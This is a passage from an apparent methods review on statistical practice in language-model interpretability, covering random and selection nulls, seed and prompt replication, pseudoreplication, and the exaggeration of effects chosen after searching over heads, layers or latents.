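Korznikov and colleagues conclude that random baselines match trained autoencoders on causal editing, but only the soft-frozen decoder did, scoring 0.73 against the trained autoencoder's 0.72. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, since it would preserve every fact and alter none. The trained autoencoder scored 0.22 above that level and the frozen decoder only 0.06 above it. Three seeds are also too few to show that the soft-frozen and trained versions are equal, since a 95% interval for their difference runs from about −0.09 to 0.11.

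At layer 19, every version, including the trained one, scored between 0.49 and 0.51. None did better than leaving the model unchanged, so their similar scores are not evidence that random directions work as well as learned ones.

The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of about 0.6 with any direction it needs to learn, whereas a purely random direction in this model's 2,304 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.02. However, the editing score fell only to 0.681 when the required cosine was 0.95, which still allows a cosine of about 0.3 with a useful direction. This supports the team's main point that a good score doesn't require accurate directions, which they present as a criticism of the metrics, not of autoencoders in general.

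Noël compared ablation effects per unit of length for 240 latents per dictionary. The trained dictionary's Hodges–Lehmann ratio was 2.10 against an untrained dictionary (95% interval 1.84 to 2.42), but only 1.19 against a soft-frozen one (1.02 to 1.39). Noël infers that most of the trained dictionary's advantage comes from its encoder. That may be too strong, because the soft-frozen decoder had also learned something. The 2.10 may also be partly due to random directions being a weak baseline.

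The ratio of the trained dictionary's effect to the baseline's depends on how tightly the baseline is frozen. Among Noël's dictionaries with a shared starting point, the trained one had 1.11 times the effect of a baseline with a minimum cosine of 0.8 (interval 0.98 to 1.27) and 1.36 times the effect of a baseline with a minimum cosine of 0.9 (1.24 to 1.58). A paper that reports an advantage over a "partly random" dictionary therefore has to state how random that dictionary was.

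### Hypothesis tests for circuits

When the claim is that a circuit carries out a task, a random sub-network can serve as the null. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, first set three strict tests that an ideal circuit should pass:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit alone outperforms the full model about as often as the full model outperforms the circuit.
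- **Independence:** once the circuit is removed, the remaining network's score is unrelated to the full model's.
- **Minimality:** removing any connection from the circuit changes its score more than removing a useless connection would.

Testing whether a circuit is minimal requires useless connections for comparison, but nobody knows which of the circuit's own connections are useless. Shi's team therefore added a random path to the circuit, removed one of the new connections and measured the change. Repeating this gives a null distribution for the effect of removing a real connection.

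| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits built into models by hand | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction (continuing a repeated sequence) | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring completion | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect object identification | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than (choosing a later year) | fail | fail | fail |

The null hypothesis in all three tests is that the circuit meets the ideal, so a circuit passes unless the test rejects that hypothesis. Using fewer prompts therefore makes a circuit more likely to pass. The equivalence test also ignores the size of the differences. A circuit that scores 0.001 below the full model on every prompt will fail, while one that scores 5 lower on half of the prompts and 0.001 higher on the rest will pass.

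Shi and colleagues also propose two more flexible tests, in which the circuit has to beat random circuits. Suppose the claim is that a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour better than 90% of random circuits do. If that were false, the circuit would beat 29 random circuits in a row less than 5% of the time, since $0.9^{29} = 0.047$. With these tests, more data make it easier to support a true claim. How hard the tests are to pass depends on how the researcher draws the random circuits, so the paper has to describe that too. They found that the published circuits are far from random sub-networks, even though most of them fail the strict tests.

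### Shuffled labels

Shuffling labels leaves the trained network intact and breaks only the link between its activations and the property under study. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) used this to check their search for latents to steer. They had Qwen3-1.7B answer introspective questions and give practical instructions, such as recipes. Among about 32,000 latents, the largest difference in average activation between the two kinds of answer was 31.55. When they shuffled the answers' labels 200 times, the largest difference averaged 1.43 and never reached 31.55, so $p = 1/201$, or about 0.005. Taking the largest difference in each shuffle accounts for their search through all the latents.

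Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen originally ranked latents by z-scores, which divide each difference by the standard deviation of the differences across latents. Shuffled labels produced higher z-scores than real ones, because shuffling makes nearly all the differences tiny and so shrinks the standard deviation too. In an invented example, the largest difference is 30 with real labels and 1.4 with shuffled ones, and the standard deviations are 1 and 0.02, which gives z-scores of 30 and 70. For the test, they used raw differences instead. Dividing by the same fixed number in every shuffle would also have worked.

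The p-value of 0.005 is probably too small because the test treats every answer as independent. The roughly 4,000 answers came from only 40 questions, and answers to the same question tend to be alike. At the extreme, if all 100 answers to each question were identical, shuffling whole questions would give differences about ten times as large as shuffling individual answers, and some could reach 31.55. Real answers vary more than that, so the finding would probably hold, but shuffling whole questions is safer.

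### Sampling noise as the null

A language model that samples its words at random gives different answers to the same prompt, even without a perturbation. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, use this variation as the null. Their method, distribution-based perturbation analysis, has four steps:

1. Sample the same number of answers with and without the perturbation.
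2. Convert each answer into a vector that represents its meaning, and compute the cosine similarity of pairs of answers.
3. Measure how far the similarities between perturbed and unperturbed answers differ in distribution from those among unperturbed answers.
4. Shuffle the answers between the two groups many times, repeat the calculation and compute the permutation p-value.

The shuffle has to be of answers and not similarities, because similarities that share an answer are not independent.

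Rauba and colleagues perturbed prompts instead of activations, but the same procedure would work for text generated under steering. They asked GPT-4 a medical question and told it to answer in various roles. The effect size for a comedian was 0.32, which was significant. The four medical roles, including doctor at 0.22, scored between 0.20 and 0.25, and none reached significance. "Robot from the future" scored 0.15.

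So a perturbation with no effect still scores above zero on this scale, because two small samples from the same distribution always differ somewhat and the measure can't be negative. The scores don't show that the comedian role has 1.5 times the effect of the doctor role, since much of both numbers may be noise. Subtracting the shuffled runs' average score from each role's score would give a fairer comparison.

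This null is unnecessary when the output measure is the KL divergence between next-token distributions, because the experimenter computes it directly from the probabilities, without sampling text.

### Why beating random weights is a low bar

A trained network differs from a random one in many ways, so beating random weights shows that training affects the score, but not that the proposed explanation is right. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts this objection and calls the test a low bar. It suggests adding nulls that keep more of the network, such as partly trained versions or a network with a single randomised block. If a finding about one block disappears when only that block is random, the finding depends on what the block learned. Some of these nulls need no retraining and take about as much compute as running the model once, so compute is rarely a good reason to omit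 them.

Stricter nulls still can't distinguish between explanations that fit equally well. The paper gives a minimal example in which a network copies its input $X$, which is 0 or 1, to two components, A and B. The output is 1 if either component is 1, so it always equals $X$. A circuit containing only A, only B or both reproduces this behaviour perfectly, and all three would beat a random network. Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves A alone and B alone, which are interchangeable, and more data would not separate them.

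Ablation results are equally ambiguous. If $X$ is 1 half of the time, zeroing A or B alone never changes the output, but zeroing both makes it wrong half of the time. The measured importance of A is therefore zero if B is intact and considerable if B is already zeroed.

A different intervention does separate the three circuits. When $X$ is 0, setting A to 1 makes the real network output 1, but the circuit containing only B still predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit containing only A in the same way, which leaves the circuit with both. We could choose these interventions because we know how the toy network was built. In a language model, researchers don't know in advance which interventions would distinguish the rival explanations.

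## Seeds, prompts and tokens as sources of variation

A result that beats every suitable control may still hold only for the texts, the random draws or the single network in the experiment. Researchers can check this by repeating the experiment and measuring how much the result changes, but what they can conclude depends on whether they vary the texts, the draws or the network.

### What counts as a replicate

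A replicate is an independent repetition of whatever the claim is meant to generalise over. If the claim is about how one network responds to factual questions, each question is a replicate. If the claim is about networks trained with a certain recipe, each trained network is a replicate, so testing one network on ten thousand questions gives only one replicate.

| Drawn afresh each time | Kept the same | What the results can generalise to |
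|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Texts and network | Other tokens in those texts |
| Prompts or texts | Network | New prompts of the same kind, given to that network |
| Control directions or control heads | Prompts and network | Other controls drawn in the same way |
| Masks or noise | Prompts and network | Other masks or noise of the same strength |
| Autoencoder seed | Network | Other autoencoders trained in the same way on that network |
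| Training seed | Architecture, data and recipe | Other networks from the same recipe |
| Model family | Method | Other models, if the sample resembles them |

"Averaged over five seeds" can refer to controls, masks or noise, autoencoders, or trained networks, so the phrase means little unless the paper specifies what the seed determined.

### Tokens from the same text

Pseudoreplication, a term the ecologist Stuart Hurlbert introduced in 1984, means counting several measurements of one unit as if they came from several units. Tokens are an obvious case. Those in one passage share a topic, a style and often a format, so a perturbation that does unusual harm at one of them tends to do unusual harm at the others. The intraclass correlation ρ measures this as the share of all variance in the effects that lies between passages. With $k$ passages of $m$ tokens each, the number of independent tokens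 that would give an equally precise mean is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{km}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

Several studies of GPT-2 small averaged over about 2 million tokens. Suppose these came as 16,000 sequences of 128 tokens, with a correlation of only 0.05 between tokens in the same sequence. Dividing the number of tokens by 1 + 127 × 0.05 = 7.35 gives an effective sample size of about 280,000. The true standard error is then about 2.7 times what the usual formula gives when it treats tokens as independent.

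Longer sequences add little to the effective sample size. A sequence of any length contributes at most 1/ρ effective tokens, which is 20 here, and a 128-token sequence already contributes 17.4. Doubling the length of every sequence increases the effective sample size by 7%, whereas doubling the number of sequences doubles it.

With 280,000 effective tokens, the error is usually still small unless the effects are very heavy-tailed. The mistake matters more when there are few units. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen had roughly 4,000 answers from 40 questions. If answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.5, the full set would provide about as much information as 80 independent answers.

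### The arithmetic of few seeds

Each seed takes a lot of compute, so most studies that repeat anything beyond prompts use three to five seeds. For $n$ seeds whose results have standard deviation $s$, the 95% interval for the mean extends $t\,s/\sqrt{n}$ on either side of the sample mean. The multiplier $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution, which accounts for $s$ being an estimate. It is 4.30 for three seeds and approaches 1.96 as $n$ grows.

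| Seeds | Half-width of the 95% interval, in standard deviations | How often mean ± 1 standard deviation contains the true mean |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.0 | 61% |
| 3 | 2.5 | 77% |
| 5 | 1.2 | 91% |
| 10 | 0.7 | 99% |

Papers often report the mean plus or minus one standard deviation over three seeds. If the effects are 0.10, 0.12 and 0.14 nats, the paper would give 0.12 ± 0.02, but the 95% confidence interval for the mean runs from 0.07 to 0.17. A standard deviation from three seeds is also unreliable. If results are normally distributed across seeds, it will be less than half the true value 22% of the time, so some of the narrowest error bars in the literature are narrow by chance.

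Readers who compare two conditions by eye can mistake a non-significant difference for a significant one. With three seeds per condition, error bars of one standard deviation stop overlapping when the means differ by 2 standard deviations, but the difference has to reach about 2.3 to be significant at the 5% level.

### When the seed picks the control

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, identified the attention heads that let several models continue a repeated sequence. Xu removed these heads and compared the damage with that caused by removing the same number of random heads from the same layers. At first, each condition had only one random draw as its control. In Pythia 1B, one of these draws raised accuracy from 4% to 36%, so Xu repeated the control with eight more seeds in each of three models.

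| Model | Accuracy, nothing removed | Original control seed | Mean of eight other seeds | Range of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 36.05% | 8.02% | 0.65% to 28.30% |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.90% | 1.12% | 0.75% to 1.95% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 6.55% | 6.73% | 3.85% to 15.60% |

Removing those particular heads presumably did cause the 36% rise, and removing them again would reproduce it. But the rise is weak evidence about the effect of removing random heads in general. Xu couldn't identify the heads responsible, because the rise persisted after the most likely candidates were restored.

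Xu advises that one control seed is enough when the control has a small effect in the expected direction, but that at least five are necessary when the effect is large or has a surprising sign. The case for this is that a control near the baseline only has to confirm that removing arbitrary heads does little, and in OLMo 1B the original seed was typical.

A single draw can't show how much the draws vary. In Pythia, one of the eight control seeds left accuracy at 0.65%, while removing the selected heads left it at 0%. With that seed as the only control, the selected heads would have looked hardly more important than random ones. With only a seed that landed near 4%, Xu's rule would have required no further checks, and nobody would have learned of either extreme. The rule also seems to call for more seeds than Xu ran. In the main OLMoE experiment, the one random control cut accuracy from 4.8%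 to 1.3%, which isn't small compared with the drop to zero from removing the selected heads. Several control seeds should be the default, since they require no training and only one more evaluation each.

### When the seed picks the damage

In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) set random fractions of a component's weights to zero, then had another language model score the damaged model's text for symptoms of aphasia, the loss of language that can follow brain damage. Their main finding is that damage to attention and damage to MLPs produce different mixtures of symptoms. The seed determines the mask, which is the choice of weights to set to zero, and the main analysis used one mask for each partial lesion.

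To see how much the mask matters, they removed 75% of the weights from one attention matrix and three MLP matrices in Gemma-3-1B, at four layers, with five masks each. They described the output by surface features such as length and repetition. The average distance between outputs was 2.51 when comparing damage to the attention matrix with damage to an MLP matrix, and 2.42 when comparing two masks for the same matrix. The ratio is 1.04, and we would expect about 1 if the choice of matrix made no difference. In a smaller test with scored symptoms, two layers and three masks, the ratio was 1.27.

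These ratios somewhat understate the real difference, because the distance between two components also includes the mask noise. Squared distances roughly add, so a ratio of 1.04 implies an underlying difference about 0.3 times the usual distance between masks ($\sqrt{1.04^2-1}$), and 1.27 implies about 0.8 times.

The main finding still holds, because it averages over many layers, models and severities. It also holds when all of a component's weights are set to zero, so that no mask is drawn. The two symptom profiles are then 8.05 percentage points apart (95% interval 4.45 to 14.46), compared with 3.73 over all severities. But Roll and colleagues write that their results didn't depend critically on the seed, which is too strong a claim for any single partial lesion, because a profile from one layer and one mask may reflect the mask as much as the layer.

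### Circuits found on resampled prompts

Results also vary across prompts, and the analysis can amplify that variation. For a single connection in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of exact effects across prompts is about half the mean, so averaging over 100 independent prompts would leave a relative standard error of only 5%. But exact effects take too long to compute for most circuit searches, so researchers estimate them from gradients. Méloux and colleagues found that these estimates often vary by more than their mean. Researchers then keep or drop each connection by comparing its average score with a cutoff, so the decision for a connection near the cutoff can change with each new sample.

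They drew 100 bootstrap datasets for each task, reran the whole search on each dataset and compared the resulting circuits. They measured overlap as the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The overlap averaged 0.56 across three models and three tasks. Two circuits of equal size with that overlap share about 72% of their connections.

Overlap was higher for newly generated datasets (0.79) and paraphrased prompts (0.80). Méloux and colleagues infer that the general mechanism is more robust to changes of wording than single connections are to sampling noise. The result for new datasets is puzzling, because they also contain sampling noise, and two of them should differ about as much as two bootstrap datasets of the same size. Perhaps the new datasets were larger, or the repeated prompts in a bootstrap sample make the cutoff less stable than fresh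 data would. A circuit may therefore change less with newly collected prompts than the bootstrap overlap of 0.56 suggests.

They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap datasets. This rule counts all connections equally, a weakness they acknowledge for the measure in general. A circuit whose core stays constant while its weak connections vary would therefore fail.

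Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, make the fringe explicit. They run a search on many random subsets of the data and record how often each component appears. Components that appear in more than a share τ of the runs are in the circuit, and those absent from more than τ are out. The method makes no decision about the rest. If each subset omits every example with probability $p$, they prove that these decisions stay the same, with high confidence, after any

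$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\ln(1.5-\tau)}{\ln p} \right\rfloor$$

additions, deletions or replacements in the dataset. At τ = 0.9 and $p = 0.9$, $r$ is 4. At $p = 0.5$ it is 0, so a useful guarantee requires a search that still works on a small fraction of the examples. In GPT-2 small, the certified circuits had up to 80% fewer connections than ordinary ones and were at least as accurate. The guarantee covers small edits to one dataset, and doesn't extend to a retrained network or a different kind of ablation.

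### Retrained autoencoders

A study that ablates SAE latents also depends on the seed that sets the autoencoder's random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*) retrained an autoencoder with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of its features were shared across seeds. An undated EleutherAI post gives 53% for 32,768 latents on the much smaller Pythia-160M. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*) trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 latents on GPT-2 and found that, on average, a feature reappeared in another run about 75% of the time.

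The three figures aren't strictly comparable, because the models, layers and matching rules differ. EleutherAI counts two latents as the same only if both their encoder and decoder directions have a cosine similarity above 0.7, while Gerasimov and colleagues compare only decoder directions. But autoencoder size probably explains part of the gap, since EleutherAI also found less overlap in larger autoencoders on the same model.

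Few individual features are near the 75% average. Most reappear in nearly every run, a smaller group reappears in almost none, and not many lie in between. With only two autoencoders, a researcher can see only whether a latent reappeared once, which roughly indicates which group it belongs to. When EleutherAI added a third seed, the share of latents without a counterpart fell from 47% to 35%.

The effect of ablating a latent depends heavily on whether it is stable or unstable. Gerasimov and colleagues removed latents from the autoencoder's reconstruction and fed the result back into GPT-2. They removed four unstable latents for every stable one, because unstable latents are active at fewer tokens (0.18%, against 0.44% for stable ones). Removing the unstable latents still changed the loss only modestly, while removing the stable ones raised it much more. A random sample of latents therefore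 mixes two groups with very different effects.

Together, the unstable features span much the same subspace in every run, although their individual directions differ. Researchers who want a reproducible ablation could remove this whole subspace instead of a single latent. Anyone who makes a claim about the effect of a particular latent should also report the share of other seeds in which it reappears.

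Scoring a finished autoencoder also involves random choices. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) ran each measure in SAEBench, the standard test suite, five times on one fixed autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B. Two of these measures use ablation. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) deletes the latents linked to a misleading cue and checks whether a classifier stops relying on it. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) deletes the latents that matter most for recognising one class and compares the damage to that class with the damage to other classes.

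| Measure | Mean score | Standard deviation over five runs | Smallest reliable difference between two single runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying texts from 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| SCR, 10 latents deleted | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents deleted | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

The last column is 3.93 standard deviations. A difference between two runs has a standard deviation of $\sqrt2\,s$, and $t$ is 2.78 when $s$ comes from five runs. On TPP, one autoencoder would have to score nearly twice as high as another before a single run of each could separate them. Averaging several runs lowers the threshold to 2.3 standard deviations for three runs each and 1.5 for five. (Chanin prints 1.6 and 1.0, which are lower than Chanin's own formula gives.)

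### Retrained networks and other models

Few researchers can afford to retrain the network itself. Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model six times to remember a code word and repeat it later. A screen for heads with unusual activity during training picked four to six of the 128 heads in each network, but the heads differed between networks. In one network, it picked four heads, all in the first layer, and removing them cut accuracy from 84% to 15%. In another, it picked four heads in the last two layers, and removing them cut accuracy from 53% to 27%.

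Xu describes the six networks as using different heads, but the results for this pair are less clear-cut. Removing from the second network the four first-layer heads that mattered in the first cut its accuracy to 25%, slightly more than removing its own. Xu takes this to mean that both networks use these heads. But the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so head 14 in one network has no particular relation to head 14 in another, and a statement about "head 14 in layer 0" applies to only one network. A simpler possibility is that removing any four first-layer heads would have harmed the second network. Xu's random control there removed heads from the last two layers, so it can't rule this out. In all six networks, however, a small set of heads did stand out.

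Differences between model families can be larger still. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three published steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The original studies each used a handful of models. Two of the methods compute a vector from examples of a task and insert it into the activations. Their success varied widely with both model family and size.

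The third method, DoLa, compares the last layer's predictions with those of an earlier layer to favour true answers. Its inventors had reported results only for the first generation of Llama models. Da Silva and colleagues confirmed an improvement for one of these models, from 26% to 32% on a test of truthful answers. Among nine other models, accuracy rose in one, stayed the same in five and fell in three, even with the best settings for each model. The average change over all ten was −0.1 percentage points. Testing the Llama model on more questions would have made its estimate more precise, but would not have shown that other models rarely improve.

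### Intervals for data with several levels

The simplest protection against pseudoreplication is to average within each unit that the claim generalises over, then compute the interval from those averages. When every unit has the same number of measurements, this gives nearly the same result as clustered standard errors, which allow measurements from one unit to be correlated. Roll and colleagues took a similar approach when they bootstrapped 112,426 scored answers. They resampled whole combinations of model, layer and severity, so that answers from one damaged model stayed together. However, their five models came from only three families, and resampling cannot make that sample broader.

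A hierarchical bootstrap imitates every level of sampling. For prompts nested in networks, it draws networks with replacement, then draws prompts with replacement within each chosen network and recomputes the statistic. It works badly with three networks. One resample in nine contains the same network three times, and the standard error for the variation between networks is on average too small by nearly a fifth. A t-interval on the three network averages is wider and reflects the uncertainty more accurately.

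Often every network receives the same prompts, so that seeds and prompts are crossed. Bootstrap resampling should then draw networks and prompts separately. The variance of the overall mean, with $n_s$ seeds and $n_p$ prompts, is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{n_s} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{n_p} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}{n_s n_p}.$$

Suppose the variances from seeds, prompts and tokens are 1, 4 and 16, so seeds contribute the smallest variance. With 3 seeds and 500 prompts, the standard error is 0.59. Increasing the number of prompts to 5,000 reduces it only to 0.58, but using 10 seeds with the original 500 prompts reduces it to 0.33 and takes a third as many runs as adding the prompts.

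When the aim is to rank things, the question is whether the ranking would come out the same with new seeds and prompts. Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed generalizability theory to answer this for educational tests. Its main summary, the generalizability coefficient, is the share of the variance in averaged scores that comes from lasting differences. For a ranking of layers by sensitivity it is

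$$G = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{layer}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{layer}} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{\text{layer}\times\text{seed}}}{n_s} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{\text{layer}\times\text{prompt}}}{n_p} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}{n_s n_p}}.$$

The interaction terms measure how much the differences between layers vary across seeds or prompts. A seed that makes every layer more sensitive by the same amount doesn't change their ranking, so that shared effect doesn't enter the formula.

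Suppose the four variances are 1, 1, 4 and 10, in the order of the formula, and there are 500 prompts. Then $G$ is 0.49 with one seed, 0.74 with three and 0.90 with ten. But a study of a single network can't separate differences between layers that persist across seeds from those specific to its own seed. It would count both as real, giving a $G$ of 0.99, which is correct for new prompts given to the same network but seriously misleading for a claim about the architecture.

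In an audit, Chanin trained four similar variants of an autoencoder with three seeds each and split the variance of every benchmark score by source. For SCR with 10 latents deleted, differences between the variants' averages accounted for 9% of the variance, and differences between seeds of the same variant accounted for 45%. If all four variants were equally good, chance differences between three-seed averages would still account for about a third of that 45%, or 15%. The observed 9% is below this, so the best estimate of $G$ is zero. For classification from a single latent, the shares were 27% and 8%. Chance accounts for less than 3 of the 27 points, so $G$ is about 0.9 for an average over three seeds.

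## Choosing layers, heads or strengths after seeing the results

Random variation makes an unbiased estimate too high about as often as too low. But when a researcher measures many heads, layers or steering strengths and reports the one with the largest effect, random error probably helped make that estimate the largest. The reported effect is therefore too large on average, even though every measurement was unbiased.

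### The best of 144 heads

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads. Suppose that ablating any one of them has no effect on some task, and that a researcher estimates each effect with an independent, normally distributed error whose standard error is 0.01 nats. The average estimate will be near zero, but the largest will be about 0.026 nats, or 2.6 standard errors above zero. If the researcher tests that head without accounting for having picked it from 144, the p-value will be about 0.009.

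| Search | Candidates | Expected largest estimate, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Layers of GPT-2 small | 12 | 1.6 |
| Heads of GPT-2 small | 144 | 2.6 |
| 32 layers, 5 strengths and 3 tokens | 480 | 3.0 |
| Latents of a medium-sized dictionary | 16,384 | 4.0 |

Candidates tested on the same prompts usually share some error, which reduces the bias from picking the largest estimate. If every pair of estimates has correlation ρ, the expected maximum error is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. For 144 heads, a correlation of 0.5 lowers it from 2.6 standard errors to 1.9.

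Researchers have good reasons to search across layers. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) found that the layers where steering works best differ considerably between concepts, so testing every concept at one fixed layer can also be misleading.

### False positives and exaggerated effects

A search can produce a false positive, an apparent effect where there is none. Testing 144 ineffective heads at the 5% level gives about seven false positives on average. A search can also exaggerate a real effect, which statisticians call the winner's curse. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call this a Type M (magnitude) error and measure it by the exaggeration ratio, the average size of the statistically significant estimates divided by the size of the true effect.

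The table gives this ratio for two significance thresholds, the usual 5% and the Bonferroni-corrected 5%/144 for 144 tests. Power is the probability that an estimate passes the threshold.

| True effect, in standard errors | Power at 5% | Exaggeration ratio | Power with Bonferroni | Exaggeration ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 2.5 | 0.5% | 3.9 |
| 2 | 52% | 1.4 | 6% | 2.0 |
| 2.8 | 80% | 1.1 | 22% | 1.5 |
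| 4 | 98% | 1.0 | 66% | 1.1 |

The stricter threshold reduces false positives but makes the exaggeration worse, because a modest effect can pass it only if error greatly inflates the estimate. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that exaggeration ratios don't help researchers interpret their results. Calculating these ratios requires a guess at the true effect, so the table is better used as a warning than as a correction.

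Picking the largest estimate exaggerates effects even without a significance test. Suppose the true effects of the heads are normally distributed around zero with standard deviation τ, and the estimates have standard error $s$. The winner's estimate is then on average

$$1 + \frac{s^2}{\tau^2}$$

times its true effect. That is a factor of 2 if the heads differ no more than the errors do, but only 1.11 if they differ three times as much. The factor is also 1 divided by the correlation between two independent sets of estimates, so a researcher can estimate it by measuring every head twice.

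Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, measured the effect of ablating each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads on its ability to continue a repeated sequence of four words. Huang used 100 prompts to choose heads and another 100 to test them. The rank correlation between the two sets of effects was 0.974, which suggests that selection exaggerated the chosen heads' effects by only about 3%. This estimate is rough because the effects may not be normally distributed, but it shows that choosing from many heads does little harm when the measurements are precise.

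### Circular analysis

Neuroscientists argued about this problem in 2009. Vul, Harris and colleagues pointed out in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition* (2009) that many brain-imaging studies reported correlations above 0.8 between brain activity and personality, higher than the reliability of the measures should allow. They blamed the practice of searching the brain for strong correlations and then reporting the size of those correlations from the same data. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues that year called the wider practice circular analysis, or double dipping.

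With 16 participants, a correlation has to reach 0.74 to be significant at the 0.1% level. A study that reports only the brain regions that pass this threshold will therefore report correlations of at least 0.74, even if the true correlations are 0.4.

Circular analysis is a fault in the procedure, and it can occur without causing errors in the result, such as false positives or exaggerated effects. Those errors can also occur without circular analysis. For example, a researcher who tests one head chosen in advance, and publishes only if the effect is significant, does nothing circular, but the published effects will still be exaggerated on average. Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, accepted that the correlations were grossly inflated but mainly blamed small samples combined with strict thresholds. Nichols and Poline (2009), in *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) "Puzzlingly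 High Correlations in fMRI Studies"*, considered the criticism overstated, partly because their field already knew that it had to account for multiple tests. But if Yarkoni is right, accounting for multiple tests doesn't make the reported correlations accurate.

### Giving the control the same search

A selection null is a control that goes through the same search as the result it is compared with. If a researcher tries a steering vector at 17 layers and reports the best result, they should also try each random control vector at all 17 layers and keep only its best result.

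Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues used selection nulls in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (August 2026), an audit of activation probes that detect whether a case breaks a written rule, such as a limit on storing personal data. Their own probe is a direction in a model's activations, and a case's score is how far its activation extends along that direction. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a random compliant case scores higher than a random violation, which is 0.50 for guessing.

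The researchers chose the best of 17 layers on validation data and then scored the probe on separate test data. Random directions that went through the same search averaged 0.71 instead of 0.50, so the probe's score of 0.95 has to be compared with 0.71. Random directions that went through the larger search used for another direction averaged 0.77.

This inflation occurred even though the test cases had played no part in choosing the layer, so held-out data alone doesn't remove it. A random direction is rarely exactly perpendicular to the difference between compliant cases and violations. At some layers it happens to point slightly the right way, and the search picks one of those layers. The alignment is accidental but real, so the direction also helps separate new cases at that layer. If a random direction's true AUROC varied between layers with a standard deviation of 0.12, the best of 17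 layers would average about 0.71.

Results on other tasks support this explanation. On true/false and sentiment tasks, random directions reached 0.50 to 0.65 with a search and 0.49 to 0.51 without one. Sampling error shrinks as examples are added, but on one sentiment task random directions still reached 0.59 with 2,000 pairs of examples. The null depends on the task and the search, so each study has to measure its own.

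Comparing scores with 0.50 can also mislead when the search differs between methods. A refusal direction, built without any compliance data, scored 0.863. It appears to carry 80% of the probe's signal when both are measured from 0.50, but only 37% when each is measured from its own null. Sadhu and colleagues prefer the second figure, although they warn against comparing margins over different nulls, and that warning applies to the 37% figure.

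A probe only reads activations and leaves the model's output unchanged, so the 0.71 doesn't measure sensitivity. But choosing the best layer has the same effect on any score that varies between layers. A random steering vector may strengthen a behaviour at some layers and weaken it at others. If its gains average zero with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best of 17 layers will show a gain of about 0.09. *Recoverable but Not Stationary* (2026) uses similar reasoning to explain why random changes to a model's weights can improve performance on a chosen task, with the best of $N$ changes giving a gain that grows as $\sqrt{\log N}$. The best change may really improve performance without having any special meaning.

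A fair comparison of methods also requires an equal search over settings for each one. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) chose its five steering layers by testing one type of vector at every layer, and later compared several types. The paper discloses that this choice of layers mildly favours the type used in the search.

### Noël's withdrawn claims

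Noël reports withdrawing five claims during the study of sparse autoencoders described earlier, and ruling out two further mechanisms before they reached a draft. Every mechanism that had held on 96 passages of text failed on 384, even though each had been statistically significant, had replicated across subsets of the data and had come with an explanation.

Finding the same effect in subsets of the original passages is weaker evidence than it sounds. If an estimate from 96 passages is too high, the estimates from its two halves average to exactly the same value. An estimate from new passages would not carry over that error.

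Some of the failures probably had causes other than selection. One withdrawn claim, that causal importance is not a property of a latent, failed once Noël measured every dictionary at the same tokens. Another comparison, between two sizes of evaluation text, used samples that shared only 7 of 240 latents, so a difference between latents looked like an effect of having more text. The number of failures to expect from selection alone depends on how many ideas Noël tried.

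### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | False positives | Exaggerated sizes | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out prompts | Reduces them | Corrects them | An arbitrary direction might do as well |
| Selection null | Reduces them | Shows what the search alone can produce | New kinds of prompt |
| Holm or false-discovery correction | Reduces them among the tests counted | No correction | Tests left out of the count |
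| Decision rule written in advance | Reduces them if the researcher obeys it | Corrects them only if the rule also fixes the candidate or requires new data | A poor rule |
| Full sweep | Lets readers judge | Lets readers judge | No corrected estimate |

Testing on held-out prompts is usually the best way to check a claim that certain heads matter. On Huang's second set of prompts, ablating one of the five chosen heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 nats on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads. None of 1,000 random sets of five heads had as large an effect. A claim that a direction is meaningful also needs a selection null, because an accidental alignment can persist on new prompts.

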